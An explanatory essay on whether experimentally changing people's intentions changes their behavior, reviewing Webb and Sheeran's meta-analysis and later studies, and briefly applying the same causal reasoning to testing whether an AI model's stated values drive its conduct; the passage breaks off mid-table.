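# Does changing people's intentions change their behavior? The experimental evidence, and its use as a test of AI endorsements

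## Why can a correlation not show that intentions cause behavior?

Psychologists have run experiments that change what people intend to do and then measure what they do. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 of these experiments and found that a medium-to-large change in intention (d = 0.66) led to a small-to-medium change in behavior (d = 0.36). Here d measures the difference between two groups, with 0.2 considered small and 0.8 large.

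*The Intention–Behavior Gap*, a later review by the same two psychologists (Sheeran and Webb, 2016), notes that programs to improve public health or save energy generally rely on frameworks that treat intention as a key determinant of behavior. If changing intentions did not change behavior, such a program could improve people's questionnaire answers without affecting what they do. Yet most research on the question measured intentions without trying to change them. Researchers asked people what they intended to do, then checked weeks or months later whether those who intended to act had done so more often than the rest. They had, but that does not show that they acted because of their intentions.

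### Intentions, attitudes and the theories that use them

In this research, an intention is a person's decision or self-instruction to perform a specific behavior. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) distinguishes intentions from goals. For example, getting fit is a goal, while being physically active five times a week can be an intention. An attitude is a person's overall evaluation of a behavior as good or bad. Many people have a very positive attitude toward exercise but no intention to do any.

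Researchers measure intentions and attitudes with short questionnaires. The psychologist Icek Ajzen's *Constructing a Theory of Planned Behavior Questionnaire* uses the example of exercising for at least 20 minutes, three times a week, for the next three months. To measure intention, respondents read a statement that they intend to do this and mark a seven-point scale from likely to unlikely. To measure attitude, they rate the same exercise from bad to good and from pleasant to unpleasant. Another item asks whether they exercised that much in the past three months. Three months later, the researchers contact them again and ask whether they did it.

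Every item deliberately repeats the same length, frequency and period of exercise, because a vague intention predicts a specific act poorly. The National Cancer Institute, the US government's cancer research agency, gives the example that intending to drive safely may not predict whether someone wears a seat belt.

Ajzen's theory of planned behavior is the best-known account of how intentions form and lead to behavior. In this theory, beliefs about a behavior's consequences produce an attitude toward it, and beliefs about what other people expect produce a sense of social pressure, which Ajzen calls the subjective norm. Beliefs about obstacles and resources produce perceived behavioral control, which is roughly a person's confidence that the behavior is up to them and within their power. Attitude, subjective norm, and perceived control together produce an intention, which produces the behavior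 if the person has enough real control over the situation. Ajzen calls intention "the immediate antecedent of behavior", meaning that attitudes and social pressure lead to action through it.

According to Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation intentions*, protection motivation theory, an account of how people respond to threats to their health, also treats intention as the most immediate and important predictor of action. Conner and Norman cite a review of 13 theories of health behavior, 10 of which included intentions. Much of this field therefore relies on the assumption that intentions cause behavior.

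### How closely intentions and behavior go together

The usual evidence that intentions cause behavior is a correlation. The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two things go together, on a scale from -1 to 1. Suppose that 100 of 200 people intend to exercise, and that 100 of the 200 later do. If r is 0, 50 of the intenders exercise and so do 50 of the non-intenders. If r is 1, all of the intenders exercise and none of the non-intenders do. If r is .42, 71 of the intenders exercise and 29 of the non-intenders do. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's convention, an r of .10 is small, .30 is medium and .50 is large.

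Measured this way, intentions predict behavior well. A 2002 review by Sheeran combined 10 meta-analyses covering 422 studies and found an average correlation (r) of .53 between intentions and later behavior, according to Sheeran and Webb. Prestwich and colleagues report that those studies had 82,107 participants and that intentions accounted for 28% (r squared) of the variance in behavior, meaning the differences in how people acted. Conner and Norman's newer summary, which draws on six meta-analyses and 465 studies, found a lower average of .42. The correlations in the six meta-analyses range from .40 for a broad set of health behaviors to .58 for driving. Attitudes predict behavior less well, at .30.

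Prestwich and colleagues report that across studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening, a median of 47% of the people who intended to act did not, while only 7% of those who did not intend to act acted anyway. These figures do not establish that an intention is nearly necessary for action but far from sufficient, because people who report no intention to exercise may also have bad knees or no free evenings, and those obstacles alone may explain why they don't exercise.

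### Three causal pictures

A woman reports in January that she intends to exercise three times a week, and when researchers call back in April, she has kept it up. At least three causal explanations fit her case.

In the first, the intention causes the exercise. She goes because she decided to, and without that decision she would stay home.

In the second, a common cause produces both the intention and the exercise. Perhaps she has exercised with a friend every Monday, Wednesday and Friday for years. This routine gets her to the gym, and it also leads her to report on a questionnaire that she intends to exercise, because she knows she will. Her statement is accurate and predicts her behavior, but doesn't influence it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates this arrangement with a barometer. A drop in air pressure causes both the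 fall in the mercury and the storm that often follows, so tampering with the barometer would not bring on a storm.

In the third case, the intention and the exercise have separate causes and happen to coincide. A leaflet at the doctor's office prompts her to intend to exercise, but she forgets within a week. Then the bus line to her office closes and she has to walk. Such coincidences don't consistently raise or lower the correlation, so they average out in large samples, and chance cannot explain an average r of .53 across 82,107 participants. Coincidence could still explain the match in a single person, one small study, or one town where the leaflets happened to reach the streets that lost their bus.

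The first two stories are harder to tell apart, because they can produce exactly the same numbers. Suppose that 100 of the 200 people have a regular exercise routine, and that 85 of them report an intention to exercise, compared with 15 of the 100 without a routine. Suppose also that intentions have no effect, so 80% of people with a routine exercise and 20% of people without one do, whether or not they report an intention. Then 71 of the 100 people who report an intention exercise (68 of the 85 with a routine and 3 of the 15 without one), compared with 29 of the 100 who don't report one (12 of the 15 with a routine and 17 of the 85 without one). The correlation is .42, the same as if intentions had caused the whole difference between the two groups.

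*Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation* (Rohrer, 2018) calls the first arrangement a chain and the second a fork. In a chain, one thing affects the next, and the correlation reflects that effect. In a fork, two things are correlated because they share a cause, though neither affects the other.

### Why not hold the common cause constant?

In the invented example there is an easy remedy. Look only at people with a routine, and the correlation disappears, since intenders and non-intenders exercise at the same rate. In symbols,

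P(intend and exercise | routine) = P(intend | routine) × P(exercise | routine)

or .68 = .85 × .80. This is what it means for two things to be independent once their common cause is known.

Psychologists do something similar with real data. They hold past behavior constant, which amounts to asking whether, among people who exercised equally often before, those with stronger intentions exercise more afterwards. The resulting figure is a partial correlation. In Conner and Norman's summary the average falls from .42 to .22. For exercise alone it falls from .42 to .18, or from about 18% of the variance to about 3%. (Conner and Norman still call .22 medium to large, but they judge partial correlations by a more lenient scale. On the scale for ordinary correlations it sits between small and medium.)

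A drop of that size suggests that much of the raw correlation comes from people continuing to do what they already did. Weinstein (2007), in *Misleading tests of health behavior theories*, argues that correlational tests tend to overestimate how accurate these theories are, especially for behaviors people must repeat, such as taking medication, dieting and exercising. For example, someone who has exercised for years is likely to report a strong intention to continue, but that report would tell a researcher little about how a new intention would affect someone who never exercises.

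The figure of .22 may still overstate the causal share, because past behavior is only one possible common cause. Rohrer gives the example of income. People with a college degree might earn $1,500 a week and people without one $700, but this doesn't show that the degree adds $800, because intelligence may affect both education and earnings. Statistical control removes the problem only if the researcher has included every relevant common cause, which Rohrer describes as a very strong assumption in most cases.

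The estimate could also be too low. If earlier intentions produced the earlier exercise, holding past exercise constant removes some of the influence the researcher is trying to measure. *Habit and intention in everyday life* (Ouellette and Wood, 1998) traces an older objection to Ajzen, who saw no use in putting past behavior into causal models because it explains nothing, just as it explains nothing to say that someone is on time because they tend to be punctual. The objection is reasonable, since past exercise stands in for something else that has stayed the same, whether a habit, a free evening or a long-held intention, and a researcher cannot tell which from the statistics.

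### Changing the intention

An experiment can distinguish whether intentions cause behavior or something else causes both. In *Current issues and new direction in Psychology and Health*, Michie, Rothman and Sheeran (2007) argue that only an experimental design can answer whether changing one thing changes another, and complain that just 10 of 42 quantitative studies in their journal that year used one.

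In an experiment, researchers assign people at random to two groups, so that differences in routine, knee health and free time are spread about equally between them. One group receives a treatment meant to change the intention, such as a persuasive message, and the other does not. The researchers then measure intentions in both groups to check that the treatment changed them, a step called the manipulation check. Without it, finding no effect on behavior might only mean that the message convinced nobody. Later, the researchers measure behavior in both groups.

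Conner and Norman describe a 2018 experiment by Norman and colleagues. About a month before students in the UK started university, the researchers randomly chose some of them to receive messages against binge drinking. Those students reported weaker intentions to binge drink than the others. Over their first six months at university, they also reported drinking fewer units of alcohol and binge drinking less often.

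With the 200 people, the design could use a hypothetical treatment that gives all 100 people in one group the intention to exercise and changes nothing else about them. In the untreated group, half intend to exercise, as before.

| Causal picture | Intenders who exercise, with no experiment | Non-intenders who exercise, with no experiment | Treated people who exercise | Untreated people who exercise |
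|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intention drives the exercise | 71 of 100 | 29 of 100 | 71 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| A routine produces both | 71 of 100 | 29 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

Without the experiment the two rows are identical. With it, they differ by 21 people. Real treatments are weaker than this one, and reality is probably a mixture of the two rows, with intentions doing some of the work and routines doing some. The size of the difference between the groups is what indicates how much. (The words "changes nothing else" hide a serious assumption, because a message that strengthens an intention may also affect behavior in other ways.)

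Researchers usually report that difference as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose the treated group averages 5 on a seven-point intention scale, the untreated group averages 4, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Then d is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. If the treated group then exercises 9.8 times a month and the untreated group 8 times, with a standard deviation of 5, d is 1.8 ÷ 5, or 0.36. Cohen called a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.36 means that the average treated person exercises more than about 64% of the untreated group. These figures are invented, but they are close to the averages that Webb and Sheeran found across their 47 experiments. Because r and d are on different scales, the .53 from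 the correlational studies can't be compared directly with the 0.36.

Correlations can overstate or understate a causal effect. Michie and colleagues note that the effect of intention on behavior is considerably smaller in experiments than in correlational studies, while the effect of the subjective norm on intention is considerably larger.

The same problem arises with an AI model's endorsements, which are its statements that it holds a value, approves of an action or means to act in a certain way. A language model asked whether honesty matters to it will probably answer that it does. Suppose it also gives honest answers whenever anyone checks. The endorsement, or whatever inside the model corresponds to it, may help to produce the honest answers. Or the same training may have produced both, much as the routine produced both the woman's stated intention and her trips to the gym. Or developers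 may have trained the two separately, on different examples, and they agree on the questions anyone has thought to ask. The difference matters to anyone who wants to rely on the endorsement in an untested situation, because in the last two cases further training could change the endorsement without changing the conduct, or the reverse. More observations of the endorsement and honest answers occurring together will not show which explanation is true, so the obvious test is to change the endorsement and see whether the conduct changes with it.

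## What did Webb and Sheeran's meta-analysis find?

A single experiment, like the one on binge drinking, tests one set of messages on one group of people. Webb and Sheeran pooled the results of 47 experimental tests to find out what usually happens. Almost twenty years later, Conner and Norman still call the meta-analysis the most comprehensive review of its kind.

### Which experiments counted

The meta-analysis included experiments that met three conditions. Researchers had randomly assigned people to a treatment or a comparison group, the two groups' intentions then differed significantly (by more than chance would usually produce), and the researchers measured behavior afterwards.

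Because the meta-analysis required a significant difference in intention, it included small experiments only if they found a big change, and some of them will have found one partly by luck. By the usual standard, a difference must be about d = 0.57 to be significant in an experiment with 25 people in each group, but only about 0.20 in one with 200 in each group.

So the average change in intention among the 47 tests is a poor guide to how easy intentions are to change. Conner and Norman cite a 2016 meta-analysis by Steinmetz and colleagues of 70 treatments designed to change intentions, whether or not they succeeded. The average effect on intentions was 0.34, about half of what Webb and Sheeran found. Webb and Sheeran were asking what follows once a treatment has changed people's intentions, so their higher average isn't an error.

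Few experiments meet such conditions. *Effective techniques for changing physical activity and healthy eating intentions and behaviour* (McDermott, Oliver and colleagues, 2016) applied similar rules to exercise and diet. The search found 9,928 records, of which 815 were examined in full and 25 were kept. Of the 790 rejected, 454 had not measured intentions, and another 28 had found no significant difference in intentions between the groups.

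According to Conner and Norman, Webb and Sheeran's meta-analysis covered different kinds of behavior, including those that protect health and those that endanger it, in both students and other people. Some studies used participants' own reports of their behavior and others used objective measures. Some followed people for less than 11.5 weeks and others for longer. Webb and Sheeran found that several of these differences affected how much behavior changed. Conner and Norman complain that research on attitudes and intentions in general focuses too much on health and too little on environmental, political and consumer behavior.

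### What such an experiment looks like

A 2008 study of indoor tanning by Hillhouse and colleagues, which Conner and Norman describe, has the right design, although it came out too late for the meta-analysis. The researchers recruited female students who tanned indoors and randomly divided them into two groups. One group received a booklet meant to discourage tanning, based on models of how people make health decisions, and the other received nothing.

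A month later, the women who had received the booklet had less positive attitudes toward indoor tanning than the others. The booklet also had a significant effect on their intentions, which is the manipulation check Webb and Sheeran required. After six months, the women who had received the booklet were tanning less often than those who hadn't.

Measuring behavior after intention makes it harder to mistake an effect of behavior on intention for the reverse. If the researchers had asked about everything on the same day, a student who had recently tanned less for another reason, such as a shortage of money, might have reported a weaker intention because of it.

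Random assignment doesn't establish that the booklet reduced tanning by changing intentions. Hillhouse and colleagues found that the change in attitudes statistically accounted for the effect, but they did not test whether the change in attitudes reduced tanning by changing intentions.

### How much intentions and behavior changed

Results measured in tanning sessions can't be averaged with results measured in units of alcohol, so a meta-analysis converts each result to an effect size, d, and averages those. It usually gives more weight to larger experiments because chance distorts their results less. If d is 0.8 in an experiment with 50 people and 0.2 in another with 450, the simple average is 0.5, but weighting by the number of people gives 0.26.

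The table shows Webb and Sheeran's averages, along with 15 comparison studies in which the treatment did not significantly change intentions. Each percentage is the share of treated people who would score above the average untreated person, calculated from d by assuming that scores follow a bell curve. A treatment with no effect would give 50%.

| | Change in intention (d) | Treated people above the untreated average | Change in behavior (d) | Treated people above the untreated average |
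|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 tests that changed intentions | 0.66 | 75% | 0.36 | 64% |
| 15 studies that did not | 0.07 | 53% | 0.20 | 58% |

In the 47 tests, about 75 of every 100 treated people had stronger intentions than the average untreated person, and about 64 did more of the behavior. Both numbers would be about 50 if the treatment had done nothing. The extra 14 who did more aren't necessarily among the extra 25 with stronger intentions, because we can't tell from group averages which individuals changed. The 0.36 effect on behavior also means that if we pick one treated and one untreated person at random, the treated person will have done more about 60% of the time, instead of 50%.

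That result is disappointing only if one should have expected a larger change in behavior, which isn't obvious from the two numbers alone. But 14 people in 100 is not trivial for a health program that can reach thousands cheaply.

### Signs that the intention mattered

On average, treatments that changed intentions also changed behavior. Webb and Sheeran reported three further results that bear on whether the change in intentions contributed to the change in behavior.

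Webb and Sheeran found that experiments with larger changes in intention also had larger changes in behavior. The correlation between the two effect sizes was .57, which is large by Cohen's convention. Squaring it gives .32, so variation in the effect on intention accounted for about a third of the variation in the effect on behavior.

That is what we would expect if intentions drive behavior, but it is weaker evidence than the experiments themselves, because nobody assigned experiments at random to produce large or small changes in intention. A ten-week course probably strengthens intentions more than a leaflet does, but it may also change behavior in other ways, such as by teaching people how to cook or use a rowing machine. Chance can contribute too. If random assignment puts a few more keen exercisers in the treated group, that group will score higher on both intention and behavior, even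 if the treatment had no effect.

The treatments in the 15 comparison studies hardly affected intentions, and they changed behavior significantly less than the other treatments did, by 0.20 compared with 0.36. This suggests that changing intentions does affect behavior. But 0.20 is more than half of 0.36, so treatments can probably change behavior in other ways too.

Webb and Sheeran's mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect on behavior passes through intentions, pointed in the same direction. In the invented exercise program from earlier, treated people scored one point higher on the intention scale than untreated people and exercised 1.8 times more a month. Suppose that, within each group, people who score one point higher on intention exercise 1.2 times more a month. The calculation is then

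total effect = effect through intention + direct effect

1.8 = (1 × 1.2) + 0.6

The one-point rise in intention accounts for 1.2 of the extra sessions. The other 0.6 is called the direct effect, although "unexplained" would be more accurate, since it includes any effect that doesn't go through the measured intention. Mediation is called full when the direct effect is zero and partial when, as here, some of it remains.

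Webb and Sheeran found that changes in intention partially mediated the effect on behavior, but a significant direct effect remained. Conner and Norman suggest that the treatments may also have raised people's self-efficacy, their confidence that they can do the behavior. The binge-drinking experiment gives this idea some support. In its mediation analysis, weaker intentions to binge drink accounted for the reduction in drinking, as did self-efficacy to a lesser extent.

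The 1.2 in the example comes from comparing people within the same group, and no experimenter decided which of them would have strong intentions. Mediation analysis therefore brings back some of the uncertainty that random assignment was supposed to remove.

### Which treatments changed intentions most

Webb and Sheeran also sorted the successful treatments by the methods they used. Incentives were the only method with a large average effect on intentions, above 0.80. Several others had averages above 0.50:

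- social encouragement, pressure and support
- material that made people aware of a risk
- information about the behavior and its outcomes
- questions about the material
- setting a goal or target
- forming a plan, including an implementation intention (a plan of the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y")
- changes to people's surroundings

Many of these methods act on attitudes, social norms or perceived risk, as expected from the theories, which say these produce intentions. The result for incentives also fits a comparison by Conner and Norman. They found little overlap, apart from incentives and goal setting, between the methods that experts expect to change intentions and the methods that seem to do so in reviews of this kind.

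The ranking is still a shaky guide to which methods work. McDermott and colleagues point out that Webb and Sheeran classified methods with an untested system, because the first standard one appeared only in 2008. They also object that Webb and Sheeran never tested whether treatments with a given method changed intentions more than treatments without it. Most programs combine several methods, so it is hard to tell which one caused an effect. The exercise and diet programs that McDermott and colleagues examined used an average of 5.2 methods.

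The results for planning show how misleading the list could be. In Webb and Sheeran's data, treatments that included a plan changed intentions by more than 0.50. Steinmetz and colleagues, who did not limit their analysis to successful treatments, put the effect of planning on intentions at only 0.10, compared with 0.35 for persuasion. Part of the gap must come from Webb and Sheeran counting only treatments that worked. The plans may also have come with persuasive material that produced most of the effect, since a plan normally helps someone carry out an intention they already have.

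Incentives raise a different difficulty because they can affect behavior directly. A reward for going to the gym gives people a reason to say they intend to go, but it also gives them a reason to go on the day, even if they had formed no intention beforehand. Incentives changed intentions more than any other method, but it is especially hard to show that those changes in intention caused the changes in behavior. Changes to people's surroundings raise the same difficulty.

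### What Webb and Sheeran concluded

Webb and Sheeran read their results as causal, writing in the summary of *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* that the change in intention "leads to" the change in behavior. In a chapter, Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues conclude from the meta-analysis that intentions do influence behavior, but that people have less intentional control over what they do than the correlational studies had suggested.

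Webb and Sheeran have both since emphasized the limits of changing behavior through intentions. On his University of Sheffield staff page, Webb writes that "motivation is not enough". In their 2016 review, Sheeran and Webb describe the change in behavior as "only" small to medium, and add that statistical simulations indicate that changing people's intentions does not guarantee a change in their behavior.

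## Have later experiments and meta-analyses found the same?

Later meta-analyses have mostly found the same. When they included only treatments that changed intentions, behavior also changed, but by less than intentions did. The size of the change in behavior varied a good deal. For diet it was larger than Webb and Sheeran's 0.36, while for exercise it was so small that one pair of researchers doubted it had any practical value.

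### Exercise and diet

Rhodes and Dickau (2012), in *Experimental evidence for the intention-behavior relationship in the physical activity domain*, used nearly the same conditions for including studies as Webb and Sheeran, but looked only at physical activity. Of 1,033 records, 11 studies qualified. On average, the treatments changed intentions by 0.45 and behavior by 0.15.

In the made-up exercise program from earlier, an effect of 0.15 would mean 0.75 more sessions a month, compared with 1.8 more for an effect of 0.36. Rhodes and Dickau concluded that the link between intention and behavior is weak and may be too small to matter in practice. They suspected that it had looked stronger because of the limits of correlational research.

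The treatments very probably had an effect on behavior, though a small one. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of averages that fit the data, ran from 0.06 to 0.23. Conner and Norman find it encouraging that the experiments with larger changes in intention also had larger changes in behavior, with a correlation of .50. But with only 11 experiments, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong more than one time in ten.

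McDermott and colleagues, who reviewed exercise and diet experiments, got results much closer to Webb and Sheeran's. The 25 reports they found described 29 treatments, which changed intentions by 0.64 and behavior by 0.41. Their search included unpublished dissertations because researchers are less likely to publish experiments that show no effect.

The average of 0.41 combines a change in behavior of 0.59 for healthy eating with one of only 0.29 for physical activity, a significant difference. Intentions had changed by 0.79 for eating and 0.57 for activity, which was not a significant difference, so the smaller change in intentions probably doesn't fully explain the smaller change in activity. The 0.29 is about twice Rhodes and Dickau's 0.15, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

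McDermott and colleagues also checked whether some techniques worked better than others. Only giving people general information about the consequences of a behavior, such as how exercise affects health, was associated with larger changes in intention. Treatments that included this information changed intentions by 0.85, compared with 0.54 for the rest. But they changed behavior by 0.40, compared with 0.42.

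This counts somewhat against the idea that intentions drive behavior. Across all the treatments, behavior changed about two-thirds as much as intention, so an extra 0.31 in intention should have brought roughly an extra 0.20 in behavior. But the comparison involved only 11 uses of the technique, so it is too imprecise to rule out a difference of that size. The programs that used the technique may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

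Another reason for caution is that nearly all the studies recruited people whose intentions were already strong. Only three had participants with weak intentions on average. Slightly strengthening the intentions of people who already plan to exercise may change their behavior less than persuading people who had no such plans.

### Changing attitudes instead

Sheeran and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy*, started one step before intentions. They selected experiments that had significantly changed people's attitudes, their sense of what others do or expect, or their confidence that they could do the behavior. They then looked at what happened to intentions and behavior.

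According to Conner and Norman, 87 treatments changed attitudes by an average of 0.47, intentions by 0.48 and behavior by 0.38. Treatments that changed norms or confidence had similar effects on intentions, 0.49 and 0.51. The gap between intention and behavior is narrower in these experiments than in Webb and Sheeran's data. This may be because the experiments didn't have to produce a significant change in intention to be included, so lucky results for intention had less influence on the average.

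Ajzen's theory, in which attitudes affect behavior through intentions, is compatible with a smaller effect on behavior than on intention. But changes in intention accounted for only part of the effect on behavior, as in Webb and Sheeran's mediation analysis, so better attitudes may also affect behavior in other ways.

The kind of attitude may matter too, since people can think exercise is good for them and still find it boring. Conner and Norman describe a 2019 meta-analysis by Rhodes and colleagues of 32 studies that measured how treatments affected people's feelings about physical activity. The treatments improved those feelings by 0.43 on average, and later activity rose by 0.38 in the 14 studies that measured it. This increase in activity is more than twice what Rhodes and Dickau found for treatments that changed intentions. It suggests that enjoyment may be a better target than intention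 for exercise programs, although making exercise more pleasant could also get people to do more of it without changing their intentions.

### Including the treatments that failed

The meta-analyses discussed so far included only studies in which the treatment had changed intentions or something thought to produce them. Two others without this requirement found smaller changes in intention.

The 0.34 mentioned earlier comes from *How Effective are Behavior Change Interventions* (Steinmetz, Knappstein, Ajzen and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis of 123 treatments based on the theory of planned behavior, from 82 papers in several disciplines. The average change in behavior was 0.50, larger than in any of the other meta-analyses and, oddly, larger than the change in intention.

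If these treatments worked mainly by changing intentions, we would expect the opposite. Part of the explanation may be that the two averages come from different sets of experiments, since Conner and Norman count 70 experiments behind the intention average. Several of the experiments also had people make if-then plans, which can change behavior without changing intentions. So the 0.50 is good evidence that programs based on the theory work, but weaker evidence that they work for the reasons the theory gives.

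The other meta-analysis covered exercise. Knittle, Nurmi and colleagues (2018), in *How can interventions increase motivation for physical activity?*, included any program for adults that measured motivation before and after, whether or not motivation improved. In 41 comparisons from randomized trials, the average effect on intention was only 0.17. In other words, the typical exercise program hardly changed what people intended to do. (Conner and Norman describe this figure as coming from 77 studies that had significantly changed intentions. In fact the 77 are individual groups within studies, and success was not a condition.)

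Knittle and colleagues also compared changes in intention with changes in activity across 54 groups. Where the effect on intention was 0.10 higher, the effect on activity was higher by about 0.055, and differences in intention accounted for 20% of the differences in activity. That fits the idea that intentions matter, but the same analysis predicted an increase in activity even in groups whose intentions had not changed. These figures compare people with their own earlier answers rather than with an untreated group, so anything else that raised both intention and activity, such as the arrival of spring, would strengthen the link.

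| Meta-analysis | Behaviors | Treatments included | Change in intention (d) | Change in behavior (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | Various | Changed intentions | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | Exercise | Changed intentions | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues | Exercise and diet | Changed intentions | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Sheeran and colleagues | Health | Changed attitudes | 0.48 | 0.38 |
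| Steinmetz and colleagues | Various | Based on Ajzen's theory, successful or not | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Knittle and colleagues | Exercise | Any, successful or not | 0.17 | Larger where intention changed more |

Some experiments probably appear in more than one of these meta-analyses, so the rows are not independent confirmations of each other.

### An experiment that worked

The binge-drinking experiment described earlier shows what can lie behind such averages. Norman, Cameron and colleagues, a team that included Webb and Sheeran, reported it in *A randomized controlled trial of a brief online intervention* (2018). They emailed 5,832 students three weeks before the students started university in a large UK city, and randomly assigned the 2,951 who completed a first questionnaire.

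Earlier research had identified beliefs associated with binge drinking among new students, and the messages addressed three of them. One message suggested ways to have fun and meet people without binge drinking, another explained how binge drinking could harm students' work, and the third gave reasons to resist pressure from friends. Each message was 200 to 260 words long and came with a video of about a minute in which students discussed the subject.

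The researchers tested two other treatments at the same time. One was self-affirmation, which psychologists use to make people less defensive about unwelcome health advice. Students rated themselves on 32 good qualities, such as keeping their word. The other was writing up to three if-then plans for avoiding binge drinking. Each student had an even chance of receiving each of the three treatments, independently of the others, which produced eight groups. This factorial design lets researchers compare everyone who received the messages with everyone who did not, because the other treatments are spread evenly across both.

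Students who received the messages also had less favorable attitudes toward binge drinking and less harmful drinking patterns. Neither self-affirmation nor the if-then plans had a significant overall effect. Norman and colleagues suggest that students who had not yet arrived at university may have known too little about the pressures to drink there to plan for them.

So for the messages, intention and behavior changed together, as the theory predicts. The main weakness is that only 892 students, or 30% of those assigned, answered the questionnaire at six months. The students who dropped out had been drinking more at the start, an average of 8.4 units of alcohol a week compared with 7.4. The experiment also relied on students to report their own drinking, and those who had read three messages against binge drinking may have been more reluctant to admit it. Random assignment wouldn't remove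 this problem, because the messages would have caused the difference in reporting.

### An experiment that did not

Sniehotta (2009), in *An experimental test of the theory of planned behaviour*, avoided that problem by using attendance records. He randomly assigned 579 people in another factorial design and tracked their visits to university sports facilities for two months. Each of his three messages addressed one source of intention in Ajzen's theory: beliefs about the consequences of a behavior, about what other people expect, and about obstacles and resources.

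The message about consequences improved attitudes but did not change attendance. The message about other people's expectations had more of the effects the theory predicts. It changed the subjective norm, perceived control, attitudes and intentions, but not attendance. Only the message about obstacles and resources changed attendance, and it had no effect on any of the beliefs or intentions that Sniehotta measured.

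So one message changed intentions and the other changed behavior, but neither changed both. If all experiments came out like this one, we would have little reason to think that intentions cause behavior.

With about 290 people on each side of a comparison, the experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.36, but it would have missed an effect of 0.15, which is what Rhodes and Dickau found for exercise, more than half the time. The message about other people's expectations may therefore have had a small, undetected effect on attendance. The apparent effect of the message about obstacles is harder to dismiss, although with three messages there is about a 14% chance that at least one would appear to work by luck even if none did. That message may also have changed something the questionnaire did not measure, such as whether people knew when the gym was open.

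Sniehotta concluded that his results support the theory's account of how intentions form, but not its account of how behavior changes. In 2014 he, Presseau and Araújo-Soares went further in *Time to retire the theory of planned behaviour*. Ajzen replied in a 2015 commentary, describing the theory in the title as "alive and well, and not ready to retire".

The meta-analysis by Steinmetz and colleagues, which Ajzen co-wrote, appeared the following year and found that programs based on the theory do change behavior by a respectable amount. This supports Ajzen's side in one respect, but it doesn't resolve the objection raised by the sports experiment, where a message based on the theory changed behavior without changing the intentions that are supposed to come first. An average effect on behavior, however large, can't show whether intentions produced it.

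### Outside health, and the 2025 verdict

Most of this evidence concerns exercise, food and alcohol. Conner and Norman point to a useful exception, a 2022 meta-analysis by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues. It covered 702 studies of persuasive messages matched to the recipients' motives. For example, an advertisement for insulation might stress savings to thrifty people and lower emissions to environmentalists. The studies dealt with environmental, political, consumer and prosocial behavior (such as helping others) as well as health.

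Compared with control conditions, the matched messages had average effects (as correlations) of .21 on attitudes, .19 on intentions and .18 on observed behavior, or d values of about 0.43, 0.39 and 0.37 if the groups were of equal size. The effects were similar for all five kinds of behavior, so they don't appear to be limited to health.

Behavior also changed nearly as much as intentions did. Conner and Norman mention that O'Keefe's 2021 meta-analysis of 317 studies of persuasive messages found the same pattern. Neither result is described as limited to messages that had changed intentions, so they may be another sign that selecting such messages exaggerates the gap between intention and behavior. However, neither result shows that the messages changed behavior by changing intentions, because a persuasive message could affect each separately.

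Conner and Norman conclude from the experiments as a whole that medium-sized changes in attitudes and intentions produce small changes in behavior. They admit that this may look disappointing, but argue that there is no evidence that other psychological targets do better. They compare it with a 2022 analysis by Maier and colleagues, which suggested that nudges, or small changes in how choices are presented, may have no effect on behavior. Doing better than nudges is therefore a weak standard, but the comparison does make an effect of 0.3 or 0.4 look more useful. To find out what produces this effect, Conner and Norman want experiments that test a single technique, such as listing the pros and cons of a behavior, and measure its effect on both the behavior and a few possible causes.

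## Is the change in behavior smaller than it should be?

Prestwich and colleagues, like Rhodes and Dickau, take the experiments as evidence that intentions matter less than the correlations suggested. But Inauen and colleagues (2016) say that Webb and Sheeran's experiments support the correlational studies.

The average change was 0.66 for intention and 0.36 for behavior. To judge whether 0.36 is smaller than it should be, we need to predict how much behavior would have changed if intentions caused behavior exactly as strongly as the correlations suggest.

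### Why behavior should change less than intention

In the invented exercise program from earlier, treated people scored one point higher on the intention scale (d = 0.67) and exercised 1.8 more times a month (d = 0.36). Suppose the program changed exercise only by changing intentions, so that each extra point makes a person exercise 1.8 more times a month. Even though the change in intentions then has its full effect on behavior, d still falls from 0.67 for intentions to 0.36 for behavior.

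The drop in d occurs because intentions aren't the only thing that affects how often people exercise. Intention scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If only intentions affected exercise, the standard deviation for exercise would be 1.5 × 1.8, or 2.7 sessions a month, and d would still be 0.67 (1.8 ÷ 2.7). But free time, bad knees and bus routes raise the standard deviation to 5 sessions, so d is only 0.36 (1.8 ÷ 5).

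If a treatment changes behavior only by changing intentions, the d values for intentions and behavior can be equal only if intentions completely determine behavior, with a correlation of 1. Nobody thinks the correlation is that high, so a smaller d for behavior is not a sign that intentions are weak causes.

### How much change the correlations predict

In the example, intentions account for 2.7 of the 5 sessions in the standard deviation, and 2.7 ÷ 5 = .54 is also the correlation between intention and exercise. This gives a simple rule for the case where the whole correlation is causal and each extra point of intention has the same effect:

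expected change in behavior (d) = change in intention (d) × r

For Webb and Sheeran's experiments, the rule predicts a change in behavior of 0.66 × .53 = 0.35 using the older average correlation, close to the observed 0.36. Using the newer average of .42, it predicts 0.28, so behavior changed more than predicted.

The table applies the rule to other meta-analyses. I calculated the predictions by multiplying published averages, and the meta-analyses don't report them. The last prediction uses .22, the average correlation after controlling for past behavior, as a rough guide to what remains once some common causes are removed.

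| Meta-analysis | Change in intention | Predicted change in behavior (r = .53) | Predicted (r = .42) | Predicted (r = .22) | Observed change in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
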